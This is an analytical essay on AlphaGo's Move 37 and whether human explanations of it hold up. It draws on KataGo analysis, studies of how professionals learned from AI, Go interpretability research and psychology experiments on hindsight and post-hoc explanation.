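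This is unlikely to have happened at Move 37. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, a post about KataGo's training, lists blind spots for unusual shapes among the known weaknesses of modern programs, and Wu also names deep, sharp tactics. The position after P10 has no ring-shaped groups and, as Wu reads it, no critical tactics. It has many plausible moves with small trade-offs between them, and he thinks programs are furthest ahead of people in such positions.

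#### Shin Jinseo's win in 2026

In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jinseo of South Korea, beat KataGo by two games to one. This is not good evidence that a top human can overrule the engine, because Shin started each game with a two-stone handicap and KataGo received only half a point of komi. Morse puts the advantage at about 18.5 points. *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网, puts Shin's chance of winning at the start of the last game at 99 per cent and reports that he had five hours, while KataGo had to play each move within 20 seconds. KataGo also could not calculate during Shin's turns, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), and Morse says that its features for handicap games were turned down.

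Shin won the second game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. He had started both with an 18.5-point lead, so he lost about 14 points of it in the second game and 7 in the third. Seven is remarkably few, and he may have lost some of those by playing safely while ahead. But KataGo gained ground in both of the games it lost, so the match doesn't show that Shin would beat it on even terms.

Morse thought that Shin was better than KataGo at reading (working out sequences of moves) in all three games, but that KataGo was much better at judging which of the resulting positions was preferable. Wu had drawn the same contrast between professionals and programs a year earlier. If they are right, the match is a reason to doubt KataGo in a complicated fight, but not in a position like the one after move 36, where the hard part was judging the resulting positions.

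#### From a number to a reason

None of these numbers shows why a move is good or bad. KataGo might rate P10 and another move as equal because both build up the lower centre, or because one builds the centre while the other takes territory on the right. Fan Hui's "invisible net" would describe only the moves that build the centre.

KataGo can narrow this down a little because it also estimates who will end up controlling each point on the board. Someone could compare these ownership maps after P10 and after P7, though nobody seems to have published the comparison. If Black's share were higher after P10 than after P7 across the thirty empty points below P10, and lower along the right side, that would support Fan Hui's account of what the stone gained and gave away. If the gain were mostly on the left, where the next fight began, his account would have left out the main benefit. Even then,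 the maps would show where KataGo predicts Black will gain but not how the stone at P10 produces the gain, and Wu doubts that anyone can usefully put that into words.

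## Whether people could learn from the move and from explanations of such moves

Even if Wu is right, players may not need words to learn from Move 37. People learn much of Go by copying stronger players and seeing what happens. If they learned to use similar moves, they learned something from Move 37, whether or not anyone had explained it correctly. A correct explanation should also help people play well in positions they have never seen.

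### Did the fifth-line shoulder hit become normal?

In the interview reprinted in *AI Finds A Way*, Silver says that humans had not known about the move but now consider it reasonable, and that "it's part of Go knowledge now".

Jasiek's memory of Takemiya's high reducing moves casts doubt on the claim that humans had not known about the move. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) confirms the background to that memory, listing Takemiya's "Cosmic" style of loose frameworks among the new ideas of 1973 to 1991. A player who favored that style would have had reason to press a fourth-line stone from above. But neither Jasiek nor Beheim names a game with such a move, and nobody seems to have published a list of fifth-line shoulder hits from before 2016 or a count from any period.

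Counting such moves would be practical. Beheim used GoGoD, a commercial collection of professional games, to obtain 56,509 games between humans from 1992 to 2015 and 31,559 from 2016 to 2024. A program could search these games for a stone on the fifth line, diagonally above a lone enemy stone on the fourth. If players made such a move once in every thousand games before 2016, the search would find about 57 cases in the earlier period and, at the same rate, about 32 in the later one. If the rate had doubled, it would find about 63 in the later period, which would be hard to attribute to chance. The comparison should use the rate per opportunity, though, because players may now leave fewer lone stones on the fourth line.

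Even a clear rise in the use of the fifth-line shoulder hit would not show that players understood the move. Beheim describes how Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, criticised a particular eighth move in 1996. The move had been gaining popularity and had a respectable win rate, but it vanished from professional play soon afterwards. Players may have dropped it because they trusted Go Seigen, and they could likewise take up a move because AlphaGo played it. If they understood the shoulder hit, they would play it more often in positions where it is among the best moves, without also playing it more often where it is a mistake.

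The indirect evidence is thin. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* compares professional games from 2000–2015 with games from 2016–2026. In the later games, players placed their stones slightly farther from the edge and slightly closer to the previous move. More shoulder hits would have both effects, since a shoulder hit is usually a high move and often a direct reply to the stone beside it, but many other changes in style would have the same effects.

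Players also cannot reuse Move 37 as a memorised answer. In *Moves to Unique Game*, Kierulf (2017) searched almost 90,000 professional games and found that a game reaches a position nobody has played before at about move 13 on average. To use AlphaGo's idea, a player therefore has to recognise the kind of position that suits it.

Corner patterns, which players call joseki, are easier to pass on because the same arrangements of a few stones recur in many games. Silver says that professionals now study and play joseki discovered by AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned without human games. That claim is easier to believe than his claim about the shoulder hit, because professionals could play these joseki just by copying the moves.

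Zhou Ruiyang, one of the analysts of the Lee match, said in a statement published by Google DeepMind (2017) that AlphaGo had made players feel freer and that they no longer ruled out any move. This suggests that AlphaGo made players more willing to try moves like move 37. KataGo's prior for P10 suggests that players who study with it also sometimes see high shoulder hits among its recommended moves. So Silver is probably right that players now find the move reasonable, but there is no direct evidence that they know when to play it.

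### Better moves and newer moves

There is much better evidence that professional play improved in general. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021, all from the first 60 moves of each game.

The researchers used KataGo to score each move by comparing the win rate after the player's move with the win rate after KataGo's own choice in the same position. If KataGo's move led to a win rate of 55 per cent and the player's to 52, the player lost 3 points and scored 97 out of 100. After allowing for differences between players, move quality on this measure hardly changed from 1950 to 2016. It rose sharply after AlphaGo's win and the arrival of other superhuman programs in 2016 and 2017.

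The researchers also identified the move at which each game first differed from every earlier game in the collection. That move should come later as the collection grows, and for decades it did. After superhuman programs arrived, players suddenly began to make it earlier.

The two changes are connected. The paper's regression estimates how much the quality of familiar and new moves changed, where "new" means the first unprecedented move of a game:

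| | Change in quality after superhuman AI | Gap between new and familiar moves |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar moves | +0.60 points | |
| New moves | +1.11 points | −0.61 before, −0.09 after |

Professionals' new moves improved almost twice as much as their familiar ones, but did not become better than them. New moves used to be about 0.6 of a percentage point worse on average, and afterwards they were almost as good.

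This makes the first reactions to Move 37 look more reasonable. Redmond and Garlock were assuming that an unfamiliar move was probably slightly worse than a familiar one. Before 2016, that assumption was right on average, at least about the first departure from known play, but Move 37 was an exception.

#### Did players just memorise the program's moves?

Players could have raised both the quality and the novelty of their moves by memorising what programs play, so Shin and colleagues tested for this in several ways. They set aside the human moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40 per cent of the total, and found that the rest had also improved. Players' replies had improved even when the opponent had just departed from KataGo's choices, where a memorised sequence would have run out. The researchers also added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the record, dated just before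 the superhuman programs arrived. If players had been copying novelties from such games, many of their new moves would no longer have counted as new, but the trend in novelty hardly changed.

The test most relevant to Move 37 covers moves 21 to 50. By move 21, 99 per cent of the games had followed a sequence not seen in any earlier game, so a player could not have memorised the best move for the whole board. Move quality still rose in this part of the game.

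These tests make it unlikely that players only memorised whole sequences, but they don't rule out memorisation on a smaller scale. Beheim compares two games, from 1916 and 2017, that diverge after the same first three moves. The same five-move pattern later appears in the same corner in both games, at moves 8 to 12 in one and moves 10 to 14 in the other. A player could have known this pattern by heart even though the whole sequences were different. A player could also have memorised a program's second choice, which would count as a departure from KataGo's move and still score well.

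Using KataGo to score moves could also inflate the measured improvement, because players who learned to imitate similar programs would score better even where those programs were wrong. This is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, since the programs beat all human players, but it could explain part of it.

The score also can't show whether professionals became better at judging fifth-line shoulder hits, even if their play improved a great deal overall. If P10 and several other moves were about equally good, as Wu reports, a player who chose any of them would score close to 100.

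### Seeing the moves and seeing the analysis

For about a year and a half after the Lee match, professionals could study AlphaGo's games but could not use the program to analyze positions. Leela Zero, an open-source program, was released on 25 October 2017, and tools such as Lizzie that display its analysis soon followed. A player could then load any position, see the candidate moves with their win rates and likely continuations, and try another move to see how the program would respond.

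In *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2020) used the delay to study which kind of access helped. They collected about 1.3 million moves by 357 Korean professionals from January 2014 to March 2020 and measured how far each move's win rate fell below that of Leela Zero's choice. The average gap was 3.5 percentage points. Their 2021 conference paper, *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, addressed the same question.

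The shortfall barely changed between the Lee match and October 2017, then dropped markedly once players had the open-source programs. Players improved in the first 50 moves but showed no visible change between moves 51 and 140, where positions are most complicated. Move 37 was in the range where professionals improved, but the fights that would show whether it had worked came later.

A comparison with conscripts strengthens the case. South Korean men have to serve 18 to 24 months in the military before they turn 29, and professionals in uniform could enter at most about one tournament a month and had little chance to study with a program. The researchers compared players who were serving when the programs became available with players who were not:

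| Period | Extra change in shortfall for players with access | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| March 2016 to October 2017 | −0.08 points | 0.13 |
| October 2017 to March 2020 | −0.28 points | 0.09 |

A negative number means that players with access improved more. An improvement of 0.28 points per move is small, but a player makes 25 of a game's first 50 moves, so it would add up to very roughly 7 percentage points. To check whether military service itself was responsible, the researchers made the same comparison for players who served in 2015, before any of these programs, and found no significant effect.

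Shin and colleagues conclude that people learn from seeing an AI's reasoning but not from seeing its actions alone. The comparison with conscripts supports this conclusion less strongly than it first appears to. The estimate for the earlier period is so uncertain that the true effect could have been anything from an improvement of about 0.34 points to a decline of about 0.18, a range that includes the improvement of 0.28 found later. The comparison shows that players with access improved after October 2017, but it doesn't rule out a similar benefit from AlphaGo's moves alone. The time trend for all players is better evidence that seeing the reasoning made the difference.

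The conscripts lacked the software, and they also missed most of the time their colleagues spent discussing the new ideas, playing them against one another and losing to them. The check on players who served in 2015 accounts for the ordinary effects of service, but not for being away while other players were rethinking the opening.

#### Was it the reasoning that helped?

Lizzie shows a player numbers and sequences of moves, much like the search record that DeepMind never released for Move 37. "Reasoning" is a generous word for this, since the display doesn't explain moves in terms of influence or territory. If it helped professionals, they learned from variations and evaluations without anyone putting the reasons into words.

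Professionals also had some explanations in words for much of the earlier period. DeepMind's commentary, which included Fan Hui's explanation of the move, came out thirteen months before Leela Zero. Any professional could read that "one must give to get", yet average play barely improved. This is only weak evidence against the commentary's usefulness, because it covered just eight games, and even a perfect lesson about one kind of exchange might not noticeably change an average over the first 50 moves of every game.

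In an essay about these findings, Karlsson doubts that visible reasoning made the difference, partly from reading online discussions among players who use Lizzie. Karlsson suggests almost the opposite, that open-source programs may have helped because they let people take in a massive number of examples. Only a limited set of AlphaGo's games was available, including 50 against itself that DeepMind released in May 2017, whereas Leela Zero could give an answer for any position a player set up, as often as the player liked.

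A reply on Karlsson's site describes something in between. It recommends watching Redmond's streams, in which he explores variations in depth and relates them to similar positions he has known, rather than just looking for drops in the win rate and repeating the program's move. If most professionals work like this, they get examples and evaluations from the program but come up with the reasons themselves. Those reasons could be good, but the program checks only the moves they lead to.

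The data can't separate these possibilities, because the same release gave players evaluations, variations, unlimited examples and a superhuman opponent to practice against. An experiment could separate them by showing one group only a program's chosen move in as many positions as they wanted, and showing another group the win rates and variations too. Both groups would then play without help.

Another limitation of the measure is that it tracks the quality of moves and not what the player knows. The researchers give the example of a 13-year-old professional who secretly used a program in an online match in September 2020. Her average shortfall over her first 50 moves was 1.0 points, compared with 2.4 in her 51 other games. Karlsson thinks cheating is too rare to explain the general trend, which seems right.

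### What else changed

Before-and-after comparisons are also reliable only if nothing else changed at the same time. For some aspects of professional play, the change began well before AlphaGo.

*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* measures "tension", or how strongly the fate of one part of the board depends on the others. The researchers add a stone at a random empty point, see how this shifts KataGo's predictions of who will own each area, and repeat this many times. If the predictions for many groups and contested areas shift together, tension is high. They illustrate the method with the position after move 75 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee.

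Tension in professional games was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, began to climb in 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled at a high level. AlphaGo did not cause the rise before 2016. The researchers connect the start of the rise with Crazy Stone, an early program that used tree search. The timing is suggestive, but online play and large game databases were spreading in the same years, and Beheim associates the internet with faster change in openings.

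Commentators admired something close to this taste for leaving things unsettled across the board in Move 37. If professionals had been moving in that direction for eight years, AlphaGo may have accelerated a trend that would have continued anyway. But the study by Shin and colleagues found that the quality of their moves had been flat until 2016, so there is better evidence that the programs caused the improvement in quality than that they caused the change in style.

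Beheim's analysis of 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024 gives another reason not to exaggerate AlphaGo's influence. The mix of opening moves changed sharply in 2018, but the pace of change soon returned to its earlier level, and no new family of openings appeared. Young professionals such as Go Seigen changed the game far more in the early 1930s, when they abandoned the old corner openings in their experiments.

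Beheim's finding and the surge in novelty can both be true because the studies cover different moves. Beheim mostly tracks the first two moves of a game, while the typical first departure from known sequences comes later. Players could have kept the same first moves and changed what followed. The date of Beheim's spike also fits the Korean data, since 2018 was the first full year in which players had open-source programs. None of the three studies tracks a particular whole-board idea, so they can't show whether any professional has played a fifth-line shoulder hit since.

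### Teaching a concept by example

A stronger test would be to teach people a specific piece of machine knowledge and see whether they can use it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) did this for chess in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, using AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned entirely by playing against itself.

Researchers developed a method for extracting concepts from AlphaZero, including some that seem to go beyond what human players know, and for finding positions that illustrate each one. Four top chess grandmasters first tried to solve such positions unaided, then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations, and finally tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than they had on the first set.

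The grandmasters learned from positions and moves, not from a verbal description of the concept. So very strong players can learn at least some of what a superhuman program has learned, even if nobody can name it. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to learn from Move 37, and it bears on Wu's doubt, because an idea that is hard to put into words can still be taught.

The study had only four players, too few to establish how large the benefit would usually be. Some of the gain could also come from getting used to the kind of puzzle, or from learning to expect that the natural-looking move is wrong. A grandmaster who had learned only to distrust the natural-looking move might do better on these positions but worse in ordinary games.

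This method also differs greatly from the way people learned from Move 37, because the grandmasters saw several positions selected for a shared concept, while the Go world saw only one position. A single example fits many rules, such as pressing from above when you have stones along the bottom, when the opponent is already strong on the side, or when you will get to play first elsewhere. All of these conditions held after Move 37. A teacher would need positions in which only one of these conditions holds. KataGo could help find them by searching for positions where a fifth-line shoulder hit is among the best moves and similar-looking positions where it is a blunder.

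### Looking for reasons inside a Go network

Some researchers have tried to find the reasons for moves in the network itself. In *Explaining AlphaGo*, Ling, Ma and colleagues (2019) studied ELF OpenGo, a public program modelled on AlphaGo Zero. They trained smaller networks, given only part of the board, to imitate its value network. They then used these networks to estimate which region a new move worked with, and then which stones in that region.

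This could in principle test Fan Hui's claim that P10 worked together with the four stones on the lower side, because one of the regions, a 13 by 13 square in the lower right corner, contains P10 and all four. But the method would be less suitable for testing his larger claim about a net across the whole board. None of the 13 by 13 regions contains both P10 and the group around D5, for example, so no single small network could represent a connection between them.

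In *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023), Zhou, Tang and colleagues looked for combinations of stones that affect the estimates of KataGo's value network. They removed stones from a position and recorded how the network's estimate changed. In an invented example, if the network estimates White's advantage at 0 without stones A and B, 0.2 with only A, 0.3 with only B and 0.9 with both, then the stones contribute 0.5 separately and the remaining 0.4 comes from having them together. The same subtraction works for larger sets, and the researchers added a second kind of term for cases in which any one of several stones is enough to produce an effect.

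The number of combinations doubles with each added stone, so the researchers chose 10 stones in each position, which gives 1,024 combinations, and treated the rest as a fixed background. The position after Move 37 had up to 37 stones, or up to about 137 billion combinations. Someone applying the method to this position would have to decide in advance which stones might matter, which is a large part of what the explanation was supposed to show.

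Most combinations had little effect, but a single position still needed roughly 100 to 250. That is too many for a person to learn from, so the researchers used guidance from professionals to pick out 50 groups of stones that recurred in different combinations, then calculated how much each group helped White or Black.

The professionals could make sense of some of the results. In one position, the network gave a low value to a white stone that they considered a wasted move. Other results confused them. In another case, the network rated three stones as a clear advantage for White, but when one of the three was replaced with a different stone, it rated them as a clear advantage for Black. Starting from an even game, these values would correspond to winning chances for White of about 73 and 24 per cent. The players could not explain the reversal.

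The confusing cases are useful evidence that the professionals didn't find a reason for everything they were shown. Their explanations of the other cases are weaker evidence, because they saw the network's numbers first and were also co-authors of the paper. The paper's title includes the phrase "let people learn", but the researchers didn't test whether the professionals could predict the value of a new group, or whether anyone played better after studying the patterns.

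Another difficulty with the method is that taking stones off the board produces positions that would never arise in a game, such as five white stones against one black stone in an area. Zhou and colleagues found that the network's estimates become distorted when one side has many more stones, and they corrected for this. Some of the puzzling values might still reflect how the network handles strange positions rather than anything it relies on in real ones.

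### A program that plays and explains

A language model can give its reasons in sentences. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes LoGos, a general language model that discusses a Go position before choosing a move. The researchers first trained it on 10 million positions with KataGo's analysis in a fixed template, 100,000 human comments on positions, and examples of reasoning from other fields such as mathematics. They then rewarded it for choosing moves that KataGo ranked highly and for estimating the win rate accurately.

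LoGos became strong. On a test of 1,000 positions, its larger version chose one of KataGo's candidate moves 88.6 per cent of the time, slightly more than a network trained to imitate top amateurs and professionals. The researchers then asked several top amateurs to judge both its moves and its explanations:

| Explanation | Move correct | Move incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 121 | 4 |
| Ambiguous | 60 | 1 |
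| Incorrect | 37 | 3 |

More than 96 per cent of the moves were correct, but only just over 55 per cent of the explanations were. Of the 218 correct moves, 97 had explanations that were wrong or that the judges could not clearly mark as right. There were only eight incorrect moves, and four of them had correct explanations. The quality of an explanation was therefore at best a poor guide to the quality of the move.

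This is unsurprising because the training reward depended on the move and the win rate, so LoGos could earn it with a bad explanation as long as the answer was good. Ma and colleagues mention that LoGos sometimes misuses the game's more than 600 technical terms. They also give an example of an explanation that is hard to grade, "establishing strong positional influence", which is broadly true of many opening moves and tells a player very little.

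Much of the commentary on Move 37 would have the same problem. Go Magic's statement that the stone connected distant parts of the board and prepared future attacks is hard to mark as wrong, and so is Silver's "beautiful pattern in the middle of the board". A panel of strong amateurs might well rate both as ambiguous.

Professionals' training has a gap similar to the one in language models' training, although most professionals understand far more about Go than their comments contain. A professional who chooses a bad move tends to lose, but giving a bad reason for a good move usually has no consequences. Practice with KataGo widens this gap because the program corrects the move at once but doesn't check the player's reason for it. Professionals could therefore have become much better at moves like P10 since 2016 while their explanations stayed as unreliable as before.

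Fan Hui's argument that Black had little to gain by invading the right side is one of the few that would change how someone plays. A player who learned it would use the fifth-line shoulder hit only when there was little to gain from invading. Another player might learn from thousands of KataGo's examples to recognise suitable positions by some other feature, perhaps the state of the centre, and do just as well while still repeating Fan Hui's reason when asked. Both would raise the average quality of professional play by the same amount.

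## Tests that separate an explanation from a story fitted afterwards

A player can choose a move for one reason and give a different reason when asked, and an observer couldn't tell from the player's results or confidence. Psychologists have studied this gap in people since the 1970s, and computer scientists have faced a similar problem in explaining neural networks. Their work suggests several ways to check an explanation of Move 37.

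### Where explanations after the fact come from

Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, tested how knowing an outcome changes people's judgement of what led to it. Students read a 150-word passage about an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Some also read a final sentence that presented one of the outcomes, often a false one, as what had happened. Students without that sentence gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57 per cent. Reporting an outcome made it seem more likely in all 24 such comparisons and roughly doubled its estimated odds on average.

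If the effect is as large in Go, someone who would have judged the players' chances equal midway through game 2 would later say that AlphaGo had about a two-in-three chance of winning at that point. The commentators were in roughly that position, since American Go E-Journal reported that they couldn't tell who was ahead at that stage.

Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed to matter. The passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students told that the British won rated this fact 5.8 out of 7 for relevance, while those told that the Gurkhas won rated it 4.1. The same could easily happen in Go. After AlphaGo won, Black's stones along the bottom looked important. If Lee had won, the territory the shoulder hit offered White might have looked important instead, and experts could have explained just as fluently why the old rule was right.

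In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students who had read an outcome to answer as if they hadn't, and they still overestimated what they would have known. Later attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures. It therefore makes sense to ask when an expert first gave a reason, though a late reason isn't necessarily a product of hindsight.

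People can also be wrong about their own reasons. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when the researchers asked directly.

Nisbett and Wilson also describe an older experiment by Maier, who asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. After they had been stuck for a while, Maier casually set one cord swinging, and most then thought of making a pendulum within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. Some people had first seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of these people credited it and denied that the swinging cord had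 helped.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own choices much as an outsider would, mainly by drawing on general ideas about what would plausibly cause such a choice. The explanation is right when those ideas happen to be right. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Other psychologists have defended people's explanations of their own choices as useful data alongside other evidence. But the experts who explained Move 37 were themselves outsiders, and their ideas about what would plausibly cause a move came from human Go.

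*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities of explanations that people often confuse. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the program reached its output. The paper is about programs that process language, but the distinction applies equally well to a Go program.

In one thought experiment, a system supposedly highlights the words in a text that led to a program's answer. In fact, it highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People using it would get better at spotting wrong answers, although the highlighting would have nothing to do with how the program worked. Similarly, even if Fan's commentary had made professionals much stronger, this would not show that it described what happened inside AlphaGo.

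Fan's commentary could still teach Go well by correctly explaining the move's merits. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists teaching among the purposes of explanation, along with assigning blame and persuading. The commentary would need to be faithful to AlphaGo's process only where Fan makes claims about that process.

### Five tests

This research suggests five questions to ask about any account of the move:

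1. Did the expert give it before knowing the result?
2. Does it agree with the program's record?
3. Does it imply a change to the board that would make the move bad?
4. Does it pick out other positions in which such a move works?
5. Would it have fitted a different move equally well?

The timing of an explanation affects how far to trust the expert's confidence, but it doesn't show whether the explanation is true. The language model LoGos gives its reasons before it chooses a move, yet the judges in the study by Ma and colleagues found many of those reasons wrong or ambiguous.

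An account of how AlphaGo chose move 37 should agree with the program's record. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement can't establish whether an explanation is faithful to a program's actual process, because it measures only how convincing the explanation is. Approval from a panel of professionals would therefore be little evidence that the account is faithful. They also think a method of explanation should work for a program's mistakes as well as its successes. Anyone who attributes move 37 to AlphaGo's view of the whole board should be able to explain, in similar terms, what went wrong after Lee's move 78 in game 4.

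The question about changing the board adapts a technique called erasure. Researchers delete the parts of an input that an explanation treats as most important and check whether the program's output changes, or delete the least important parts and check whether it stays the same. In Go, an account that attributes the move's merit to particular stones should fail if removing those stones doesn't change the program's output.

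Jacovi and Goldberg describe a method in which people try to predict a program's output from only the input and an explanation. In a similar test, players could read an account of Move 37 and then look through unfamiliar positions for places where a fifth-line shoulder hit works. An account may describe the original position well and still not help players find those places.

The test that is easiest to overlook is whether an account would also have fitted a different move. LoGos explains its move at B12 by writing that the stone can "resonate" with an earlier one at B14, and elsewhere it writes that a stone at R8 "creates resonance" with R5. B12 was the only correct answer in its position, but a player could say the same of almost any stone with a friendly stone nearby. *AI Finds A Way* cites the LoGos work as a sign that models can now justify their actions in English, which they can, but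 this kind of justification would sound just as good for a worse move.

Researchers could run this last check on human experts, borrowing from Fischhoff's false outcomes and Maier's useless hint. They would show strong players a little-known position, since move 37 is now too famous to use, and a move that a program had supposedly chosen there. Half the players would see the program's best move, and the other half would see a move several points worse. Both groups would then explain why their move was good. If a separate panel found the two sets of explanations equally convincing, a convincing explanation from an expert would not be evidence that a move is good.

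### How the main accounts compare

The forum post *O Meien on AlphaGo* offers an unusually general account to compare with the others. It discusses a book by the professional O Meien and describes what seems to be the Japanese professional view, that programs play close to the opponent's strong areas to make the opponent overconcentrated, with too many stones working on too small an area. The post lists shoulder hits among the moves that can do this. Applied to Move 37, the idea would be that White already had plenty of stones on the right, so adding more there would gain White little.

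| Account | Predates the result | Agrees with AlphaGo's record | Implies a change that would spoil the move | Picks out other positions | Rules out other moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan: a sign of AlphaGo's confidence | Yes, by his own report | No | No | No | No |
| Kierulf: it made the earlier stones work | No | Not if it means a plan | Yes | Barely | Partly |
| Fan: an "invisible net" with the lower side | No | Makes no claim | Yes | Partly | Barely |
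| Fan: White was already strong on the right | No | Makes no claim | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Overconcentration | No | Makes no claim | Yes | Yes | Barely |
| Silver: a pattern that won the game | No | Makes no claim | No | No | No |
| Go Magic: it connected distant parts of the board | No | Makes no claim | No | No | No |

Fan's remark about confidence is the only account in the table that predates the result, and the only one that plainly conflicts with how AlphaGo worked. The net explanation doesn't count as an early account. Fan says he saw the stones' connection within ten seconds, but the note he says he wrote at the time doesn't mention a net.

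Fan's argument about White's strength does best on these tests. It implies that the shoulder hit would be worse if White were weaker on the right, for instance without the stones at Q14 and R14, because Black could then gain more by invading. Players can apply it by looking for sides where an invasion would gain little. It also gives a reason to prefer P10 to P7, though not to every other way of pressing White from above.

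Kierulf's account does badly only if readers take it to describe a plan. The claims by Silver and Go Magic don't explain why AlphaGo played at P10, because neither would have to change if it had played at O9 and won. They might still be true in some sense.

Professionals can make claims that are much easier to check. In *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, a commentary on a game the program played against itself, Fan asked Gu and Zhou about an early exchange. They replied that it was unusual but lost nothing. An engine can check that claim in minutes by comparing the expected score with and without the exchange. The claim is also close to what Wu later reported about Move 37, and far more modest than most of what people have written about that move.

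### Taking one stone out of the net

Fan's image of the net is the best-known account, and a fair way to test it is to remove one of Black's stones on the lower side. If those stones work together with the shoulder hit at P10, as Fan says in the commentary that Plaat quotes, P10 should lose some of its value without one of them.

K4, which AlphaGo had added at move 29, is a good stone to remove. It stands below the left edge of the thirty empty points under P10, so White could enter that area more easily without it. Kierulf also treats K4 as one of the stones that the shoulder hit justified, so the same test applies to both accounts.

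Removing any black stone makes Black's position worse, so a drop in Black's expected score would prove nothing by itself. What matters is how P10 compares with another move. The tester would have KataGo evaluate the position after P10 and after P7, first with K4 in place and then without it. For the second pair, the tester would also adjust komi to bring the game back to roughly even, because a program's estimates are less informative when one side is far behind. These invented figures show Black's expected score in points:

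| Position | After P10 | After P7 | Advantage of P10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K4 in place | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| K4 removed, result that supports the net | −1.5 | 0.5 | −2.0 |
| K4 removed, result that counts against it | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In the supporting case, P10 equals P7 when K4 is on the board and falls two points behind when it isn't, so P10 and K4 are worth two points more together than separately. Zhou and colleagues used this kind of subtraction to measure combinations of stones, and found that adding a white stone to a combination sometimes reduced White's advantage. If P10 turned out to be better without K4, the two stones' functions would partly overlap, which would be strong evidence against Fan's claim.

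The tester should decide beforehand how large a difference counts, perhaps one point, and repeat the test with several KataGo networks and all eight orientations of the board. Otherwise, the tester might mistake half a point of noise for evidence of a net.

A two-point drop could also have another cause. P7 is closer to Black's lower stones, so it might gain value without K4 because those stones would need more protection. To check this, the tester could move the stone from K4 to K3 instead of removing it. Black's lower stones would be about as safe as before, but K3 faces the centre less effectively. If P10 still fell relative to P7, the net would be the better explanation. However, moving a stone by one line might have too small an effect to measure, which would leave the test inconclusive.

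Erasure also requires removing a stone that the account doesn't depend on. Black's stone at O16, near the top, is suitable, but Fan's wording makes the prediction unclear. He attributes the potential to the lower side, which excludes O16, yet he also describes a net "across the board", which could include it. If removing O16 hurt P10 as much as removing K4 did, that would support the board-wide version over the more specific one. Fan would need to say which he meant, because an account that either result would confirm isn't yet precise enough to test.

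Nobody seems to have published this test, although anyone with a decent graphics card could run it. It would show whether KataGo's evaluation supports Fan's account of why the move was good. Someone at DeepMind would have to run it on AlphaGo's networks to learn whether the same combination of stones raised AlphaGo's estimate.

### Whether words can explain the move

A defender of the commentators can concede most of the gaps in the table. Explanations in Go are often partial, and Fan's argument about the right side answered the main objection to the shoulder hit. KataGo later supported his view of the exchange as a whole, and he had no such program to consult in 2016. So he saw something about the move's merit that most professionals had missed, even if he left out much of what made it good.

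A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the move calls all such explanations "just-so" stories offered after the fact, and predicts that the next generation of Go programs will invalidate them, just as AlphaGo invalidated earlier ones. KataGo belongs to that next generation, and the prediction was half right. KataGo's analysis undermined the claim that the move decided the game, but not the claim that the exchange was acceptable for Black.

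Wu, in the same discussion, has a better argument for doubting verbal explanations. He thinks the choice comes down to a general sense of which positions are preferable, so nobody could practically explain the move in words. He suspects that most attempts would stop people's curiosity without giving them a real reason. If today's professionals do judge such moves differently, he thinks this comes mainly from practicing with programs and seeing newer styles of play, and much less from reasons they could state.

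An invented example shows how Wu could be right. Suppose 24 small features of the position each shift the comparison between P10 and another good move by 0.2 points. If 13 favour P10 and 11 favour the other move, P10 leads by 0.4 points. Removing any two of the 13 would make the moves equal, so no single feature is the reason for choosing P10. A commentator who names one of the 13 says something true but explains very little, and a complete list would be too long to use.

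The argument is weaker when the question is why P10 wasn't a bad move. Professionals thought it was bad, rather than 0.4 points worse than P7, largely because it gave White territory on the fourth line. One large error can have a short correction, and Fan's point that White could already expect much of that territory may be most of the correction here. So a sentence or two may explain why the move wasn't bad, even if no sentence can explain why it was better than the other good moves. By Wu's own account, it may not have been better than all of them.

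Biddulph, who opened the discussion, expects that people who study long enough can understand strategies like this one, at least in principle. He suggests an ambitious test in which a reader studies an explanation, then looks at a series of similar boards, judges whether such a move would be good, finds the right point and says why. The chess grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero's moves managed something like the first parts of this test without a verbal explanation. Biddulph may therefore be right that people can learn these strategies, and Wu may be right about the difficulty of putting them into words, in which case a well-trained player would find the right move but be unable to say why it was right.

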